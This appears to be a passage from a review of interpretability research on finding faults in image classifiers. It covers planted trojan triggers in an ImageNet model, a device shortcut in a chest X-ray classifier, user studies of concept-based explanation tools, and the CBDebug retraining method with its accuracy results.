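A competition tested the method on an ImageNet classifier with 16 planted faults, called trojans. For one trojan, the organisers added training images that contained forks but were labelled "cicada", and the trained network predicted "cicada" for 30.8% of images with a fork. Nicolson compared the classifier's concept sensitivities with those of a clean network and, for each affected class, listed the five concepts whose sensitivity had increased most.

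For 12 of the trojans, 100 crowd workers saw only these lists and picked the trigger from eight options. They were right 29% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for guessing, with a range of 8% to 74% depending on the trojan. The other four triggers were secret, but the entrants knew which classes were affected and could test as many words as they liked. Nicolson's team followed up on odd entries in the lists and identified all four triggers: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant.

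Interactive searching therefore looks much more effective than reading a fixed list, although the comparison isn't fair. The searchers had developed the method, and all four secret triggers were everyday objects, which are easy to put into words. Nicolson doubts that the searchers would have found triggers based on an image's style.

The thesis also describes a more realistic fault. Nicolson took a chest X-ray dataset and removed every patient who had atelectasis (a collapsed lung) but no support device, such as a tube or pacemaker. A classifier trained on the remaining images could recognise atelectasis by the devices. Of the 50 sentences from medical reports that ranked highest for atelectasis, 44 referred to devices, compared with 13 for a classifier trained on all the images.

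A test set with the same bias would have hidden this fault. The biased classifier had an AUC of 0.81 for atelectasis on such a set, compared with 0.68 on the ordinary test set. The class-level ranking revealed the fault without any test images, but having a normal classifier for comparison helped. The normal classifier's top sentence for atelectasis was also about a tube, so a user who saw only its ranking might have suspected that it was faulty too.

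### Moving between a class and its images

Some faults are easier to recognise in individual images. Huang and colleagues tested ConceptExplainer with nine computer science graduate students and one data analyst, none of them experts in deep learning. Sessions averaged 86 minutes. The tool uses ACE to find concepts in a GoogLeNet classifier and TCAV to score them. Users can compare classes, browse one class's concepts, or open a single photograph to see how each concept influenced the classifier's prediction.

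In the class view, one participant objected that the top concepts for a class were patches of background and that others should rank higher, which suggests that the classifier may rely on backgrounds. In the image view, a couple of participants looking at the class "tiger cat" noticed without prompting that some of the photographs showed real tigers, so the labels in the dataset were wrong. One of them had first wondered why a concept for tiger cats showed tiger stripes, and found the answer in the photographs.

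A class-level score might have led this participant to blame the classifier for a mistake in its data. But the image view raised questions that the tool couldn't answer, such as why a network misclassified a photograph despite strongly positive concepts. Four people had trouble matching the concepts to parts of the photograph, and some concepts made no sense to participants. The study had no control group or list of known faults, so it can't show how many problems people missed or whether a simpler tool would have worked as well.

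People also have to recognise a shortcut as a fault. In the railway experiment described earlier, most participants didn't mind if the simulated AI relied on the background. Müller and Klausing also found that their response depended on what else the AI got wrong. When its concept photographs showed people at the same distance from the tracks as in the original, matching backgrounds made no difference to the ratings. When the distances varied, participants rated the AI higher if the backgrounds matched. An AI using the background as a shortcut would produce this combination of matching backgrounds and varying distances, so participants gave the AI some credit for the background just when it had missed the most important feature.

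### Removing the concepts that people reject

In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) asked six computer science graduate students to find shortcuts, then measured how removing those shortcuts affected the model. The instructions explained shortcuts with the example of wolves and snow, so the participants knew what kind of fault to look for.

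The students examined two types of concept bottleneck model. PIP-Net's concepts are visual, each shown as ten image patches. Post-hoc CBM's concepts are short texts, such as "hooked seabird beak" or "forest". One task was to tell waterbirds from landbirds in a dataset where most waterbirds appear on water. The other was to tell cats from dogs, with indoor and outdoor scenes as the shortcut.

Two students judged each trained model. For PIP-Net's visual concepts, they agreed in 97.9% of cases on birds and 82.4% on cats and dogs. For Post-hoc CBM's text concepts, they agreed in 51.4% and 44.8%. The students may have found it easier to see that a patch shows bamboo instead of a bird than to decide from text whether a concept is irrelevant. But PIP-Net also had 100 to 200 concepts, compared with 10 to 30 for Post-hoc CBM. If the percentages include concepts that both students kept, many obviously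 harmless concepts could have raised PIP-Net's agreement. The study had no reference answers, so the best way to assess the students' choices is to measure how those choices affected the models.

Deleting the rejected concepts didn't always help. Enouen and Galhotra therefore developed CBDebug, which retrains the model on reweighted images. It trains a second classifier to distinguish the real combinations of rejected concepts and class labels from combinations with shuffled labels. If $\eta$ is the estimated probability that an image's combination comes from the shuffled set, the image gets the weight

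$$u = \frac{\eta}{1-\eta}.$$

A waterbird on water is typical of the biased data, so it might have $\eta = 0.2$ and a weight of 0.25, while a waterbird on land might have $\eta = 0.8$ and a weight of 4. CBDebug also mixes pictures of rejected concepts into the low-weight images without changing their labels, so that these concepts predict the class less well.

The table shows accuracy for the group of images on which each model did worst, which is where a shortcut does most damage:

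| Model and task | Original | Concepts removed | Removed, then ordinary retraining | CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net, birds | 71.9% | 74.4% | 72.5% | 79.4% |
| PIP-Net, cats and dogs | 52.4% | 55.0% | 53.3% | 57.3% |
| Post-hoc CBM, birds | 25.8% | 13.9% | 33.2% | 51.9% |
| Post-hoc CBM, cats and dogs | 84.5% | 73.9% | 84.4% | 89.3% |

CBDebug improved all four models, but the results for Post-hoc CBM on birds varied widely, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. After ordinary retraining, that model had replaced the deleted backgrounds with others, such as "water" and "bamboo". Finding a shortcut once is therefore not enough if using it still improves accuracy on the training data.

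When GPT-3.5-turbo chose the text concepts instead of the students, CBDebug reached 58.3% on birds and 87.5% on cats and dogs. This old language model was about as useful as the six students for this task, where spotting a shortcut mostly means knowing that a forest isn't part of a bird. A list of concepts for the whole model exposed the faults here, but these models use the listed concepts directly. IBD and TCAV explain classifiers that don't use such a list, so people relying on them could reject a concept that the classifier never used.

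### Medical experts and unfamiliar explanations

In medicine, recognising a shortcut may require expert knowledge. Nicolson used TCAV to check whether the melanoma classifier described earlier relied on rulers and dark corners. The score for "ruler" was above the random level in one layer and below it in another, and the evidence for dark corners was weak. The vectors for the medical signs did not help either. Even in their more accurate version, the vectors for regular and irregular blood vessels were more similar to each other than to the vector for any other sign. Nicolson concluded that their scores could not be interpreted, so a dermatologist would have had no sound basis for judging the classifier.

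The thesis also includes a study in which nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar looked at 65 ultrasound images of the fetal head and estimated how far along each pregnancy was. They normally take measurements for this, so estimating by eye was unfamiliar. They went through the images three times, at least a day apart: first without help, then with a model's estimate, and finally with the estimate and an explanation. The explanation came from a version of ProtoPNet, so it showed similar regions from training images without naming what they had in common.

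People's average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimates and to 14.3 with explanations as well, but the second improvement was not statistically significant. The model's error was 9.4 days. Adding explanations made six people more accurate and four less accurate, by up to 4.6 days.

Participants reported less trust in the model after seeing the explanations, although they followed its estimates slightly more. One wrote that the heatmaps and boxes "often bore no relationship to the test image". Another couldn't understand why some of the examples came from completely different stages of pregnancy. Either complaint could mean that the model is faulty or that it uses features people don't, and the participants had no way to tell which.

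The researchers had not planted a fault, but they measured how often participants moved towards the model's estimate when it was worse than their own. This happened in 12% of cases without explanations and 10% with them. Everyone saw the explanations in the third round, so practice alone could account for this small difference.
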